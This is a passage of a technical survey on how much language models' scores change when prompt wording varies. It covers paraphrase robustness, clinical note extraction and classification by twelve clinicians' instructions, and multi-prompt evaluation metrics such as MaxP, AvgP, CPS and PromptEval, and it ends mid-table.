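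Flan-T5-3B, Flan-T5-11B and T0++ were also less steady on the unfamiliar format. Their standard deviation was higher for classification than for question answering in 11 of 12 comparisons and tied in the other. Results were mixed for Alpaca, Vicuna and WizardLM, which were trained mainly on general instructions or conversations. Many of their scores were too low to interpret, because a model that gets nearly everything wrong can look steady. Alpaca, for example, never had a mean F1 above 20 on relation classification.

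### Four annotators and ten samples

A small test of ChatGPT from the same period produced a much larger gap. In *Exploring the Feasibility of ChatGPT for Event Extraction*, Gao, Zhao and colleagues (2023) asked it to find the word that signals each event in a text and to assign the event to one of 33 types. For one experiment, they gave four annotators, all well-educated professionals, five attempts each to write a good prompt, and scored the prompts on ten samples. F1 scores ranged from 26.92 to 66.67 and did not rise consistently as the annotators revised their prompts.

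Ten samples contain very few events. In another experiment with 20 samples, ChatGPT's precision and recall are consistent with 33 reference events in total, so ten samples would have about 16 or 17. If the model returns about as many events as there are in the reference, one more correct answer raises F1 by roughly 6 points. The 40-point gap is probably too large to be noise alone, but the test cannot show which prompt would do best on other texts. The gap is also between the highest and lowest scores among as many as 20 prompts, and comparing the extremes of that many prompts tends to widen it.

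Other results in the same paper show how unstable scores on such small samples are. ChatGPT scored 64.0 on 20 randomly chosen examples, but 30.5 on 20 examples of frequent event types and 32.8 on 20 examples of rare ones. Frequent and rare types together make up all the events, so if the prompt was the same, a typical random sample should have scored much closer to 30 than to 64.

The annotators' prompts also weren't necessarily paraphrases, because each person could decide what to explain and which examples to include. Such choices affect accuracy. When Gao and colleagues removed the definitions of event types from their own prompt, F1 fell from 64.0 to 52.1 on the 20 random samples. The test is better evidence that people write very different prompts for a complex schema than it is that small wording changes cause 40-point swings.

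### Teaching a model to treat paraphrases alike

If new instructions fail because they lie too far from familiar ones inside the model, bringing them closer should help. Sun and colleagues tried this with a soft prompt, a short series of learned number vectors that sits in front of the instruction, where words would normally go. They took about 1,000 training examples for each of two models and had GPT-4 paraphrase the instructions. They then adjusted ten such vectors, leaving the model itself unchanged, to minimise

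loss = (1 − λ) × CE + λ × KL, with λ = 0.8

CE, the cross-entropy, is low when the model gives the right answer a high probability. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the model's probabilities for each piece of the answer change when a paraphrase replaces the original instruction, and is zero if they don't change. The KL term alone would reward a model for giving the same wrong answer to every paraphrase, so the loss needs both terms.

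On the BIG-bench tasks, the soft prompt raised Alpaca-7B's accuracy with new wording from 42.9% to 46.6%, and Flan-T5-3B's from 51.9% to 53.7%. Accuracy with familiar wording hardly changed, so the gap between familiar and new wording shrank from 4.7 points to 1.3 for Alpaca and from 4.2 to 2.2 for Flan-T5. Without the KL term, the soft prompt raised accuracy by only 0.1 and 0.2 points. Fine-tuning all of Flan-T5's parameters on the paraphrases lowered its accuracy with new wording to 42.3%.

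This intervention partly supports the distance explanation. For Flan-T5-3B, accuracy rose most on yes/no questions, where the distance between new and familiar instructions also fell most, from 30.1 to 27.9. But on question answering outside MMLU, accuracy rose a little even though the distance grew slightly. The method also depends on good paraphrases. With paraphrases from Llama-2-13B instead of GPT-4, Flan-T5's accuracy with new wording was 50.8%, lower than without a soft prompt.

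Later work on training for robustness is less encouraging. In *Prompt-Robust Language Models*, Sadrieh and Štefánik (2026) trained four Llama 3 and Qwen3 models of up to 8 billion parameters on 48 datasets and tested them on 11 datasets from other kinds of task, using several templates for each. Training on several templates usually beat training on one. The simplest schedule, in which each training update uses examples from only one template, worked about as well as any other. It raised Llama-3.2-1B's score on the worst template from 0.210 to 0.363 on ROUGE-L, another word-overlap score. When an update mixed templates, different templates pushed 57–64% of the model's parameters in opposite directions.

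One of the tested methods, PPCL, adds a penalty for disagreement between paraphrases, much like the KL term. For the Llama models, it reduced disagreement on the kinds of task used in training, but the advantage disappeared on new kinds of task. With every method, a gap of 40–57% of performance remained between the best and worst wordings. The comparison didn't include soft prompts, so it doesn't show whether they would do better on these models.

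### Methods that work without retraining

In *When Punctuation Matters*, Seleznyov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2025) compared five robustness methods on eight Llama, Qwen and Gemma models, with up to 9 billion parameters, across 52 classification and multiple-choice tasks. They varied layout, such as capital letters, separators and option labels, but not wording, so their results apply to paraphrases only by analogy. The baseline was a prompt with two solved examples. For each method, they tested whether the gap between the best and worst scores across ten layouts became significantly smaller.

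- Batch calibration works out the model's average preference for each answer over a group of inputs and subtracts it. It narrowed the gap on six of the eight models and raised accuracy on all eight.
- Template ensembles average the model's probabilities over several layouts. They narrowed the gap on four models but lowered accuracy, partly because one bad layout can drag the average down.
- Sensitivity-aware decoding penalises answers whose probability changes when random parts of the input change. It ranked last on a measure of classification quality.
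- Fine-tuning on examples in varied layouts raised accuracy the most but narrowed the gap on only one model.
- Fine-tuning with an added penalty for disagreement gave lower accuracy and a wider gap than fine-tuning without it.

Batch calibration assumes that the possible answers are about equally common, a limitation that matters for clinical and scientific data. When Seleznyov and colleagues made one answer correct for 90% of the examples, batch calibration's performance dropped more than any other method's and fell below that of the plain two-example prompt. Batch calibration also needs a fixed list of answers, so it can't be applied directly to a task like listing the drugs in a note.

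Results also varied more across layouts when the model wrote its answer than when the researchers compared the probabilities of the allowed options. For Gemma 2 9B, the standard deviation across layouts was about 16 points with written answers and 1.5 with probability comparison. This is a problem for extraction, where the model usually has to write its answer.

Larger models were much less sensitive to wording. On ten of the tasks, the average gap between the best and worst wordings was 3.2 points for GPT-4.1 and 4.5 for DeepSeek V3, compared with 16.1 for Llama 3.1 8B and 19.0 for Qwen 2.5 7B. Size may not be the only reason, since these models also differ in their training. The two larger models still had gaps of 8 to 10 points on some tasks.

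Users often can't see the probabilities of a commercial model, so Seleznyov and colleagues replaced averaging with a majority vote over the answers from several layouts. This reduced the average gap to 1.8 points for GPT-4.1 and 2.8 for DeepSeek V3, and barely changed accuracy. An extraction system could similarly keep only the items that most templates return, but it would have to run the model once per template and decide when two differently written items are the same.

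## Twelve clinicians' instructions for reading medical notes

Most people who write instructions for studies of wording are researchers or students who know how a language model works, but a surgeon who wants a list of the drugs in a patient's notes usually doesn't. Ceballos Arroyo, Munnangi and colleagues (2024), in *Open (Clinical) LLMs are Sensitive to Instruction Phrasings*, therefore hired medical professionals to write instructions for sixteen tasks on hospital records, and ran every instruction on seven models. Six of the tasks involve extraction from a given text, which the experiments with students' instructions barely tested.

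### How twenty writers became twelve

The researchers hired twenty people from at least ten countries, including the United States, Nigeria, Pakistan and the Philippines. The group included physicians, surgeons, nurses, medical writers and editors, so some may not have treated patients. Each person received a description of every task, the expected output and an invented example note, then wrote one instruction per task in English. The instruction only had to make the model return a valid label or, for extraction, a list of items. The work took about five hours on average and paid $25 an hour.

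The researchers then read all the instructions. If any of a writer's instructions missed the goal of the task or did not ask for valid output, they dropped everything that person had written. They also dropped anyone who had not finished all the tasks. Twelve people remained, which gave twelve instructions per task.

This screening probably makes the models look steadier than they would be in a hospital, where nobody checks an instruction before a colleague uses it. But the writers never saw the models' output, so they couldn't reword an instruction that produced a bad list, as a doctor could.

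Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues call the twelve instructions for a task semantically equivalent, but they are not strict paraphrases, because each writer decided how much to explain. In one task, for example, the model must decide whether a patient meets a clinical trial's criterion for alcohol abuse. *Cohort Selection for Clinical Trials From Longitudinal Patient Records* (Spasic, Krzeminski and colleagues, 2019) reproduces the guidelines for that task, which define alcohol abuse as current drinking above the recommended weekly limit. If an instruction instead tells the model to look for any history of alcohol abuse, the model can follow it correctly and still be marked wrong. Differences between the twelve scores therefore reflect what the writers chose to specify as well as how they phrased it.

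### Sixteen tasks and seven models

The death-prediction task uses MIMIC-III, a database of anonymised records from over 40,000 intensive-care patients at one American hospital. The other tasks come from the i2b2 and n2c2 challenges, a series of public competitions in clinical language processing.

| Type | Task | Test records |
|---|---|---|
| Extraction | Medications (2009 challenge) | 251 |
| Extraction | Medical problems, tests and treatments (2010, three tasks) | 256 each |
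| Extraction | Risk factors: coronary artery disease (2014) | 514 |
| Extraction | Drugs (2018) | 202 |
| Classification | Asthma, coronary artery disease, diabetes and obesity (2008, four tasks) | 507 each |
| Classification | Trial criteria: abdominal surgery, alcohol abuse, drug abuse, speaks English, makes own decisions (2018, five tasks) | 86 each |
| Classification | Death in hospital (MIMIC-III) | 160 |

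Three of the seven models had extra training on medical material. To see what that training changed, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues compared Asclepius with Llama 2 Chat 7B, Clinical Camel with Llama 2 Chat 13B, and MedAlpaca with Alpaca. The seventh model, Mistral 7B Instruct, was not paired with a clinical model. All seven date from 2023 and have at most 13 billion parameters, so newer models may well be less sensitive to instruction wording.

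The pairs are only approximate. *Opportunities and Challenges for ChatGPT and Large Language Models in Biomedicine* (2023), a review, lists both Clinical Camel 13B and MedAlpaca as derived from the original LLaMA. If that holds for the versions in this study, Clinical Camel differs from Llama 2 Chat 13B in its base model as well as its medical training, and MedAlpaca was built from LLaMA, as Alpaca was, rather than from Alpaca itself.

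Many notes were too long for the models, because the instruction, the note and the answer together had to fit into 2,048 tokens (the word pieces that a model reads), or very roughly 1,500 words. The researchers therefore cut each long note into pieces and ran the model on each one. For extraction, they merged the lists from all the pieces. For classification, they counted a patient as positive if the model gave a positive answer for at least one piece.

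The classification rule can magnify a small effect of wording, because a false alarm on any piece of a note is enough to misclassify the patient. Suppose a patient without the condition has a note in eight pieces. If one instruction causes false alarms on 5% of pieces, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95⁸, or 34%. If another instruction causes them on 2% of pieces, the chance is 15%. A 3-point difference per piece becomes a 19-point difference per patient. The two instructions might produce much more similar results in a model that could read the whole note at once.

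Scoring also differed between the two kinds of task. For classification, the researchers compared the model's scores for the allowed labels at the first token of its reply, so unreadable output could not lower an instruction's score. Doctors, however, work with the written reply, and Seleznyov and colleagues found that written answers vary much more than label comparisons when a prompt's layout changes. For extraction, the model wrote a list of up to 256 tokens per piece, which the researchers scored by exact-match F1. An instruction that prompts an introductory sentence or a dose after every drug uses up those tokens sooner.

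### How far the scores moved

The largest gaps between the best and worst instructions were about 0.4 F1 in extraction and 0.6 AUROC in classification. AUROC cannot exceed 1.0, so the worst instruction in that classification task scored about 0.4 or less, which is below chance. With that instruction, the model tended to rank patients without the condition above patients who had it.

These are the extremes of 42 model-task pairs for extraction and 70 for classification. The appendix gives the mean and standard deviation over the twelve instructions for each pair, which allows an estimate of a more typical gap. The table averages those figures over the six extraction tasks and the ten classification tasks.

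| Model | Mean F1 | Standard deviation of F1 | Mean AUROC | Standard deviation of AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 Chat 7B | 0.35 | 0.058 | 0.76 | 0.112 |
| Asclepius 7B (clinical) | 0.30 | 0.027 | 0.74 | 0.091 |
| Llama 2 Chat 13B | 0.30 | 0.054 | 0.85 | 0.098 |
| Clinical Camel 13B (clinical) | 0.27 | 0.094 | 0.59 | 0.104 |
| Alpaca 7B | 0.13 | 0.047 | 0.53 | 0.058 |
| MedAlpaca 7B (clinical) | 0.27 | 0.051 | 0.64 | 0.084 |
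| Mistral 7B Instruct | 0.23 | 0.072 | 0.90 | 0.046 |

Across the seven models, the standard deviation between instructions averages 0.058 for F1 and 0.085 for AUROC. If scores are normally distributed, twelve of them span about 3.3 standard deviations on average, so the typical gap between the best and worst instructions would be about 0.19 F1 or 0.28 AUROC. These gaps are at most half the headline figures, but still large. Llama 2 Chat 7B, the best model on extraction, leads every other model except Alpaca by less than 0.19 F1. Among the six models other than Alpaca, the choice of instruction could therefore matter more than the choice of model.

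Some of the classification gaps depend on very few patients. Spasic and colleagues, who built a system for the same trial-selection challenge, report that three of its criteria (alcohol abuse, drug abuse and making one's own decisions) each had only three of 86 patients in the rarer class. Each patient in that class is in a third of the comparisons used to compute the criterion's AUROC, so if a change of wording moves one of them from the top of the ranking to the bottom, AUROC falls by 0.33.

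The largest standard deviation in the study was 0.238, for Llama 2 Chat 13B on the decision-making task. Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues open their paper with the best and worst instructions for Clinical Camel on alcohol abuse, an example that depends on how the model ranked three people.

Small samples can't explain all the variation, though. The obesity and asthma tasks each had 507 records, yet the standard deviation was 0.177 for Asclepius on obesity and 0.145 for Llama 2 Chat 7B on asthma. The drug extraction task has only 202 notes, but they contain 10,575 mentions of drugs, according to *Developing a natural language processing system using transformer-based models*. Scores on that task still varied by 0.04 to 0.13, depending on the model. Differences of that size would very probably reappear on new notes.

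The strict scoring rule is probably part of the reason extraction scores were low. Llama 2 Chat 7B averaged 0.61 on medications but 0.33 on medical problems. A problem is often a phrase of several words, which gives a model more ways to miss the exact reference text. No model averaged more than 0.12 on coronary artery disease, and scores that low are of little use for comparing instructions.

In their abstract, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues call the clinical models "especially brittle", meaning unusually sensitive to wording. The averages support this only for Clinical Camel on extraction. Asclepius varied less than its general counterpart, Llama 2 Chat 7B, on all six extraction tasks, and slightly less on average in classification. MedAlpaca varied more than Alpaca in classification, but Alpaca was close to chance there, so it had little accuracy to lose. The results show more clearly that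 the clinical models were less accurate. Asclepius had a lower mean F1 than Llama 2 Chat 7B on every extraction task, and Clinical Camel trailed Llama 2 Chat 13B on five of the six. MedAlpaca was the exception, beating Alpaca on all six.

The cause of the sensitivity is uncertain. *A Zero-shot and Few-shot Study of Instruction-Finetuned Large Language Models* (2023), which also found that wording affected results on clinical and biomedical tasks, suggests that the models' training instructions may have been too similar. That explanation would fit the evidence that unfamiliar wording lowers accuracy, but neither study tested it on clinical models.

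### Which clinical model is best at finding drugs

Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues report the best, median and worst of the twelve scores. One of these figures alone is not enough to compare models. In drug extraction, Clinical Camel's best score was the highest among the three clinical models, but its median was the lowest. MedAlpaca's best score was close to Clinical Camel's, and its median was higher. Asclepius had about the same median as MedAlpaca, but its scores varied much less.

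| Model | Mean F1 on drug extraction | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Asclepius | 0.43 | 0.042 |
| MedAlpaca | 0.43 | 0.086 |
| Clinical Camel | 0.37 | 0.128 |

The gap between the best and worst scores must have been larger for Clinical Camel than for Asclepius. Clinical Camel's twelve scores had a standard deviation of 0.128, so they must span at least 0.24, while Asclepius's standard deviation of 0.042 means its twelve scores can span at most 0.21.

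Clinical Camel had the highest best score of the three but the lowest median. (Alpaca, a general model, did worse still, with a mean of 0.19.) The best score matters to a hospital that tests several instructions and gives all its staff the winner. The best scores in this study are probably a little too high, because it used the same 202 notes to pick the best instruction and to score it. If each doctor types their own request, the median is a better guide, along with some idea of how badly an unlucky wording can do, and Asclepius would be the safer choice.

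The same reversal appears in the averages over all six extraction tasks. With the best instructions, Clinical Camel could beat Llama 2 Chat 13B, but with the worst it scored much lower. To reach the average of the best scores, a user would need the best instruction for every task, and few of the writers came near that.

### Writers who were good at one task

To compare the writers, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues measured how far each person's instruction scored above or below the median instruction for the same task and model. Only about half the writers beat the median with any consistency. Half of the instructions for any task score above the median by definition, so the important question is whether the same people keep doing well.

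The appendix ranks the instructions for each task from 1 (best) to 12 and gives each writer's median rank across the seven models. Averaging those ranks over tasks shows that skill at one kind of task did not carry over to the other. The table covers five of the twelve writers, and its extraction column leaves out drug extraction because the published rankings omit it.

| Writer | Average rank, classification (10 tasks) | Average rank, extraction (5 tasks) |
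|---|---|---|
| Expert 9 | 5.2 | 8.4 |
| Expert 11 | 5.3 | 5.8 |
| Expert 6 | 6.8 | 2.8 |
| Expert 8 | 7.0 | 3.0 |
| Expert 2 | 8.6 | 6.0 |

Expert 9's instructions had the best average rank in classification and one of the worst in extraction. Experts 6 and 8 wrote the best extraction instructions, but their classification instructions were average. Ranks could also vary widely between classification tasks. Expert 7's instructions had a median rank of 1 on decision-making and 12 on alcohol abuse, so at least four of the seven models did best with the decision-making instruction and at least four did worst with the alcohol abuse instruction. However, both tasks have only three patients in the rarer class, and the models may all have misclassified the same patient.

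Experience with language models did not explain the differences. Most of the writers had used them before, yet some novices consistently wrote better instructions than some experienced users. The experienced users had most likely worked with larger commercial models, which may be less sensitive to wording, so they may have learned little about how to instruct a 7-billion-parameter model. Hospitals therefore still need to test instructions on labelled notes for each task, even when an experienced user writes them.

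### Race and sex in mortality prediction

An overall score can also hide differences between groups of patients. Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues split the 160 patients in the mortality task into 111 White and 49 non-White patients, and separately into 84 men and 76 women, then calculated AUROC for each group under each of the twelve instructions.

Llama 2 Chat 7B and Asclepius both tended to do worse for non-White patients. The difference in AUROC varied with the instruction, reaching 0.21 for Llama 2 Chat 7B and 0.35 for Asclepius. Differences by sex were smaller, up to 0.16 for Llama 2 Chat 7B and 0.19 for Asclepius. Llama 2 Chat 7B did worse for women with all twelve instructions, though the size of the gap varied.

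The researchers suggest that medical staff may write notes differently about Black and White patients, though they point out that "non-White" covers very different groups of people. They also warn that a clinician would probably not notice if a harmless-looking change in wording made the model worse for some patients.

These gaps are based on small numbers of patients and deaths. According to *Robustness of Clinical and non-Clinical Instruction Finetuned Models*, the study's code repository, the mortality data follow the preparation steps of an earlier project, *Hurtful Words* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2020), which reports a death rate of 13.2%. This implies about 21 deaths among the 160 patients and, if the rate was the same in both groups, only about six among the 49 non-White patients. Each of those six patients accounts for a sixth of the comparisons that make up the group's AUROC, so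 moving one of them from the top of the ranking to the bottom lowers it by about 0.17.

By a rough calculation, if the true AUROC were 0.75 for both groups, the standard error of the difference would be about 0.14. Chance alone would then produce a gap larger than 0.28 in about one sample in twenty. The gap of 0.21 for Llama 2 Chat 7B is well below that. The gap of 0.35 for Asclepius is above it, but it is the largest of twelve, and the largest of several gaps is more likely to be extreme by chance.

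Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues knew about the problem and used only two broad groups to reduce it. Two of them, Amir and Wallace, had studied it earlier with van de Meent in *On the Impact of Random Seeds on the Fairness of Clinical Classifiers* (2021). They trained classifiers on MIMIC-III with different random seeds, which are arbitrary numbers that control the chance elements of training. They found that performance for particular groups of patients varied substantially between seeds, even when overall performance was similar. They also warned that samples become too small when a study combines minority groups with fairly rare conditions. An instruction's exact wording is another arbitrary choice, and it may change subgroup scores in much the same way without any link to race or sex.

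There is better-supported evidence that models trained on these records serve some groups worse. Zhang, Lu and colleagues tested 57 prediction tasks on MIMIC-III, using 15,892 records for mortality alone, and found statistically significant differences that often favoured the majority group. This makes a racial gap plausible, but their models worked without written instructions, so the study does not show whether wording changes the gap.

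Reporting the uncertainty next to each gap would help readers judge such results. *One Size Fits None* (2025) does this for a mortality task by randomly resampling the patients 1,000 times and recalculating the difference between groups each time. The resulting intervals were wide for many of the smaller groups. *Beyond Demographic Balance* (2026), a study of mortality prediction on MIMIC-IV, the successor to MIMIC-III, adds that a model can have a high AUROC but poor sensitivity, meaning that it ranks patients well but still misses many of those who die. A gap in AUROC therefore doesn't measure how many more deaths the model would miss in one group than in another.

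The researchers kept only a tenth of the test set because they had limited computing power. Running the same twelve instructions on all roughly 1,600 patients would cut the standard error to about a third of its current size, enough to distinguish a gap of 0.2 from chance.

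## Thousands of paraphrases and the choice of which score to report

Instructions from twelve clinicians per task were enough to show that the highest-scoring model can change with the wording. With hundreds of instructions per task, a researcher can see the whole range of scores but must then choose which one to report. Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) argue in *State of What Art?* that the choice depends on who will use the score.

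### Two hundred wordings of one task

Mizrahi and colleagues used 39 tasks from three benchmarks. Ten come from LMentry, a set of simple language exercises such as writing a word without a given letter. Fifteen come from BIG-bench Hard, which contains difficult classification and multiple-choice questions. The other 14 are the BIG-bench Lite tasks for which Sun, Shaib and Wallace had already collected instructions from graduate students. None of the tasks is extraction, but LMentry is similar in that a program has to read the model's free-form answers.

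For the first two benchmarks, GPT-3.5-Turbo wrote the paraphrases, about 5,000 in all. It did so in three ways, each starting from the benchmark's own template:

- rewording the template directly
- describing the task first, and then writing new templates from the description
- describing the task, writing instructions from examples of inputs and outputs, and turning the two into a template, each in a separate request

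One member of the research group then read every paraphrase and removed the faulty ones, 10% of those for LMentry and 16% of those for BIG-bench Hard. A second person checked 375 of the paraphrases. The two agreed on 95% of the LMentry sample and 92% of the BIG-bench Hard sample. Cohen's kappa, which discounts agreement expected by chance, was 0.77 for LMentry and 0.49 for BIG-bench Hard. Kappa can be low despite high agreement when nearly every item deserves the same verdict, so the 0.49 is less poor than it looks.

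The paper reports 240 valid paraphrases per task for LMentry and 175 for BIG-bench Hard, but its table of counts implies about 219 and 147. The higher figures match the totals before the faulty paraphrases were removed. The headline figure of 6.5 million instances (each is one model answering one input under one template) is also based on the higher figures, so it is probably somewhat too large.

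Checking the paraphrases mattered little for comparing models. Rankings with and without the faulty paraphrases had a rank correlation between 0.95 and 0.99. Checking may still matter for extraction, because a paraphrase that changes "mentioned" to "taking" lowers every model's score against the reference list, even if the ranking stays the same.

The main experiment covered 16 instruction-tuned models with 80 million to 15 billion parameters, and a smaller one covered four OpenAI models. The researchers scored each template on at most 100 inputs to save money. They ran only the 11 largest open models on BIG-bench Hard, where they added an example of the expected output format to every template.

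### First with one wording, last with another

On a task about words that sound alike, GPT-3.5-Turbo was the best of the four OpenAI models with one paraphrase and the worst with another. T0++ ranked first of 11 models on a BIG-bench Hard task with one template and ninth with another. Two Alpaca models were among the best on an LMentry task with one template and came last with another.

The examples with open models are extreme by design, because Mizrahi and colleagues picked the two templates that disagreed most on each task. With 147 templates there are more than 10,000 pairs to pick from. To describe all the templates at once, the researchers used Kendall's W, a statistic for how far a panel of judges agrees on a ranking. Here the judges are the templates and they rank the models:

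W = 12 × Σ(Rᵢ − R̄)² / (m² × (n³ − n))

Here m is the number of templates, n is the number of models, Rᵢ is the sum of model i's ranks across all templates, and R̄ is the average of those sums. W is 1 if the ranking is the same under every template, and falls towards 0 as the rankings diverge.

Take three invented models and four templates for the drug-listing task, with these F1 scores:

| Model | Template 1 | Template 2 | Template 3 | Template 4 |
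|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.22 | 0.38 | 0.20 |
| B | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| C | 0.66 | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.42 |

Model A is first with template 1 and last with the other three, so its rank sum is 1 + 3 + 3 + 3 = 10. B's is 6 and C's is 8. The average rank sum is 8, the squared distances from it add up to 8, and W = 12 × 8 / (16 × 24) = 0.25.

With four templates, a W of 0.25 means no agreement on average, though it may look like slight agreement. The mean rank correlation between pairs of templates is (mW − 1)/(m − 1), which is zero here because template 1 reverses the ranking that the other three share. With 200 templates, W is nearly equal to the mean correlation.

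W ranged from 0.27 to 0.54 on the LMentry tasks and from 0.63 to 0.87 on BIG-bench Hard. With the students' instructions, 7 to 12 per task, it ranged from 0.32 to 0.91. The higher values on BIG-bench Hard may be partly due to the format example in every template, since Pecher and colleagues found that results vary less with templates that specify the task fully. W also depends on which models are compared. If one model is far better than the rest, it will rank first under every template, so a high W doesn't show that wording has no effect on the scores.

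Small edits could change accuracy greatly. On the task of writing a word without a given letter, replacing "excludes" with "lacks" in one template raised the accuracy of Flan-T5-XL from 19% to 81%. The same edit lowered the accuracy of the smaller Flan-T5-large from 54% to 12%. All published accuracies on this task are multiples of 1/26, so it seems to have only 26 inputs, one per letter of the alphabet. A model that answered "cat" every time would score 88%. These changes may therefore reflect a switch from one stock answer to another more than a change in how well the model understood the request.

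### A different score for each user

Mizrahi and colleagues propose three summary scores. Let ε(i) be a model's score on a task with template i.

- **Maximum performance:** MaxP is the highest ε(i). It suits a developer who will build one fixed template into a product and can afford to look for a good one.
- **Average performance:** AvgP is the mean of ε(i) over all the templates. It suits the makers of a model, who cannot know how people will phrase their requests.
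- **Combined performance score:** CPS = MaxP × Sat, where Sat = 1 − (MaxP − AvgP). The second factor, which they call saturation, is high if the best template is not much better than the average one. They recommend CPS for choosing a model for a platform with many uses, such as a chatbot.

For the three invented models, each score picks a different winner:

| Model | MaxP | AvgP | Sat | CPS | Lowest score |
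|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | **0.80** | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.20 |
| B | 0.52 | **0.50** | 0.98 | 0.51 | **0.49** |
| C | 0.66 | 0.49 | 0.83 | **0.55** | 0.40 |

On LMentry's rhyming task, Falcon-Instruct-7B and Vicuna-13B had the highest maximum score of any model, 0.74, but averaged only 0.17 and 0.15 across paraphrases. Across LMentry, LLaMA-based models kept up with T5-based models in maximum performance but tended to have lower averages, because many paraphrases made them fail almost completely.

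For a given average, CPS rises with the maximum only until the maximum reaches (1 + AvgP)/2, and then it falls. A model can therefore improve its CPS by doing worse with its best template. Falcon's CPS on the rhyming task is 0.74 × 0.43 = 0.32. If its best template had scored only 0.60, the average over some 200 paraphrases would hardly have changed, and CPS would have been 0.60 × 0.57 = 0.34. Reporting both MaxP and AvgP avoids this problem and takes no more space than reporting one of them with CPS.

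Mizrahi and colleagues advise developers to retest the highest-scoring template on new inputs, because the highest of 200 scores on 100 inputs will usually overstate that template's accuracy.

The score from a benchmark's own template is also a poor estimate of a model's average score across paraphrases. Among the OpenAI models, the original template scored higher than the estimated average of the paraphrases in 29 of 40 comparisons. For davinci, the oldest of these models, it scored 21 points higher on average. On most of the 39 tasks, the three open models that scored best with the original template were not the three best by average or by maximum score.

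### How papers have reported their templates

Researchers have reported results across several templates since about the start of instruction tuning. Leidinger, van Rooij and Shutova (2023), in *The language of prompting*, describe the 2021 release of T0 as the only model release to show how performance varied across prompts. Wei and colleagues also reported a mean over several templates in 2021.

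Mizrahi and colleagues point out that MMLU, BIG-bench and HELM, a widely used evaluation suite from Stanford, each have a single template per task, and that LMentry averages over three. The reports on LLaMA, PaLM, GPT-4 and Gemini did not disclose the templates behind their scores. Developers have one good reason to withhold templates, because published test instructions can leak into training data, but nobody else can then repeat the measurement.

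Using the same template for every model can put some of them at a disadvantage. Leidinger and colleagues tested five models with up to 30 billion parameters on 550 prompts that differed systematically in grammar and vocabulary. Prompts that were best for one model often lowered another's accuracy by more than 20 points. With its best prompt, the instruction-tuned model OPT-IML 1.3B correctly classified 97.6% of the film reviews in one dataset, but with the same prompt it did barely better than chance on another film review dataset.

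The researchers also could not predict which wording would work best. "Appraisal" and "commentary" often worked better than "review", although most of the relevant instructions in OPT-IML's training used "review". Leidinger and colleagues recommend reporting the mean and variance over a large set of prompts. Anyone who must use a single prompt should choose it separately for each model and dataset, on held-out data.

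Sclar and colleagues instead reported the gap between the best and worst scores. Later papers tend to quote their largest gap, 76 points, rather than the much smaller median.

The best and worst scores show that at least one reasonable template works on these inputs and at least one fails. They also show whether the choice of template could overturn a comparison with another model, but not how common good or bad templates are. Falcon's average score on the rhyming task was 0.17, so at most about a third of the paraphrases can have reached 0.5. A reader who knew only its best score of 0.74 and a worst score near zero might assume that a typical paraphrase gets about 0.4.

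The pair also doesn't show which templates produced the scores. If the same template is worst for every model, it is probably a bad template and people can stop using it. If each model does worst on a different template, there is no safe one to recommend. Publishing the score for every template would show which is the case and require no extra runs.

A hospital may care more about the unluckiest doctor's results than about the average, so the worst score has some appeal as a guarantee. But like the gap, it depends on how many templates the researchers tried. A low percentile, such as the score that 95% of templates reach or exceed, is much less affected.

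### Estimating the whole distribution from a few runs

Estimating percentiles requires running many templates. MMLU has about 14,000 questions, so running 100 templates on one model takes 1.4 million answers. *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs* (Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduces PromptEval, a method that needs only two to four times as many answers as a single template does, or roughly 28,000 to 56,000.

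PromptEval borrows from the statistics of school exams, where examiners compare pupils who sat different questions. Templates take the place of pupils. Each template i has a quality θᵢ, each question j has a difficulty βⱼ, and the probability of a right answer is

P(right) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − βⱼ))

On a question of difficulty 0, a template of quality 1 has a 73% chance of success and a template of quality 0 has 50%. On a question of difficulty 2, the chances are 27% and 12%. The method then has four steps:

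1. Run a small sample of template–question pairs, balanced so that every template and every question comes up about equally often.
2. Fit the qualities and difficulties to the results.
3. Estimate each template's score by combining the answers it actually produced with predicted results for the questions it never saw.
4. Sort the estimated scores and read off the percentiles.

The more refined versions treat a template's quality as depending on features of its text, such as the number of line breaks or a numerical summary of its meaning. Results from similar templates can then help estimate the quality of a template with few runs.

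With 200 answers per model and task, around 1% of the full number, PromptEval estimated the middle of the distribution accurately, but it needed more answers to estimate the extremes. Its estimates are therefore least reliable at the extremes, which include the worst templates. The formula also gives each template a single quality for all questions, so it can't represent one wording working better on short notes and another on long ones, although the features of the text may still help predict their overall scores.

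Maia Polo and colleagues read the median as typical performance, the 95th percentile as what an expert prompt writer could achieve, and the 5th percentile as what a novice might get. But these percentiles describe the researchers' own pool of templates. On MMLU, the templates varied mainly in layout, following the approach of Sclar and colleagues, and it is hard to see how the 5th percentile across changes in separators and capitalization could represent the results of a surgeon who has never used a language model.

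They also ran the full experiment on 15 open models, with 100 templates each. Averaged over all MMLU subjects, the gaps between the best and worst templates were fairly small, and Llama-3-70B-Instruct came first with every template. Within a single subject, the gap was around 10 points for most models. Part of that gap is chance, since a subject has only about 250 questions on average. But a template that helped in one subject also often hurt in another, and these effects cancelled out in the overall average. An extraction score averaged over many fields could look equally steady while the scores for doses or dates changed a lot between templates.

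### A tuned template for every model

Sadjoli, Siefken and colleagues (2025), in *Optimization before Evaluation*, also object to the shared template, but they favor tuning the template to each model over averaging across paraphrases. A company that builds a product always tunes the template to the model, so the useful comparison is between models that each have a tuned template. An average over paraphrases that nobody would deploy doesn't measure how well a model would work in the company's product.

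Sadjoli and colleagues tested five anonymous models from 2024 on three public datasets and five internal datasets from business software. They used an automatic method to tune the instruction for each model. GPT-4o criticised the model's answers to a few training examples and proposed a new instruction, which the method kept only if it scored higher on up to 100 validation examples. The models' rankings before and after tuning agreed only weakly, with an average Kendall's tau of 0.23 over the eight datasets (1 means the same order, −1 the reverse). Sadjoli and colleagues conclude that companies should tune the instruction for each model before choosing a model.

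One of the internal datasets is an extraction task, in which the model turns delivery notes into JSON fields. These are the F1 scores on its 96 test documents:

| Model | Original template | Tuned template | Change in rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 59.9 | 60.7 | 4th to 5th |
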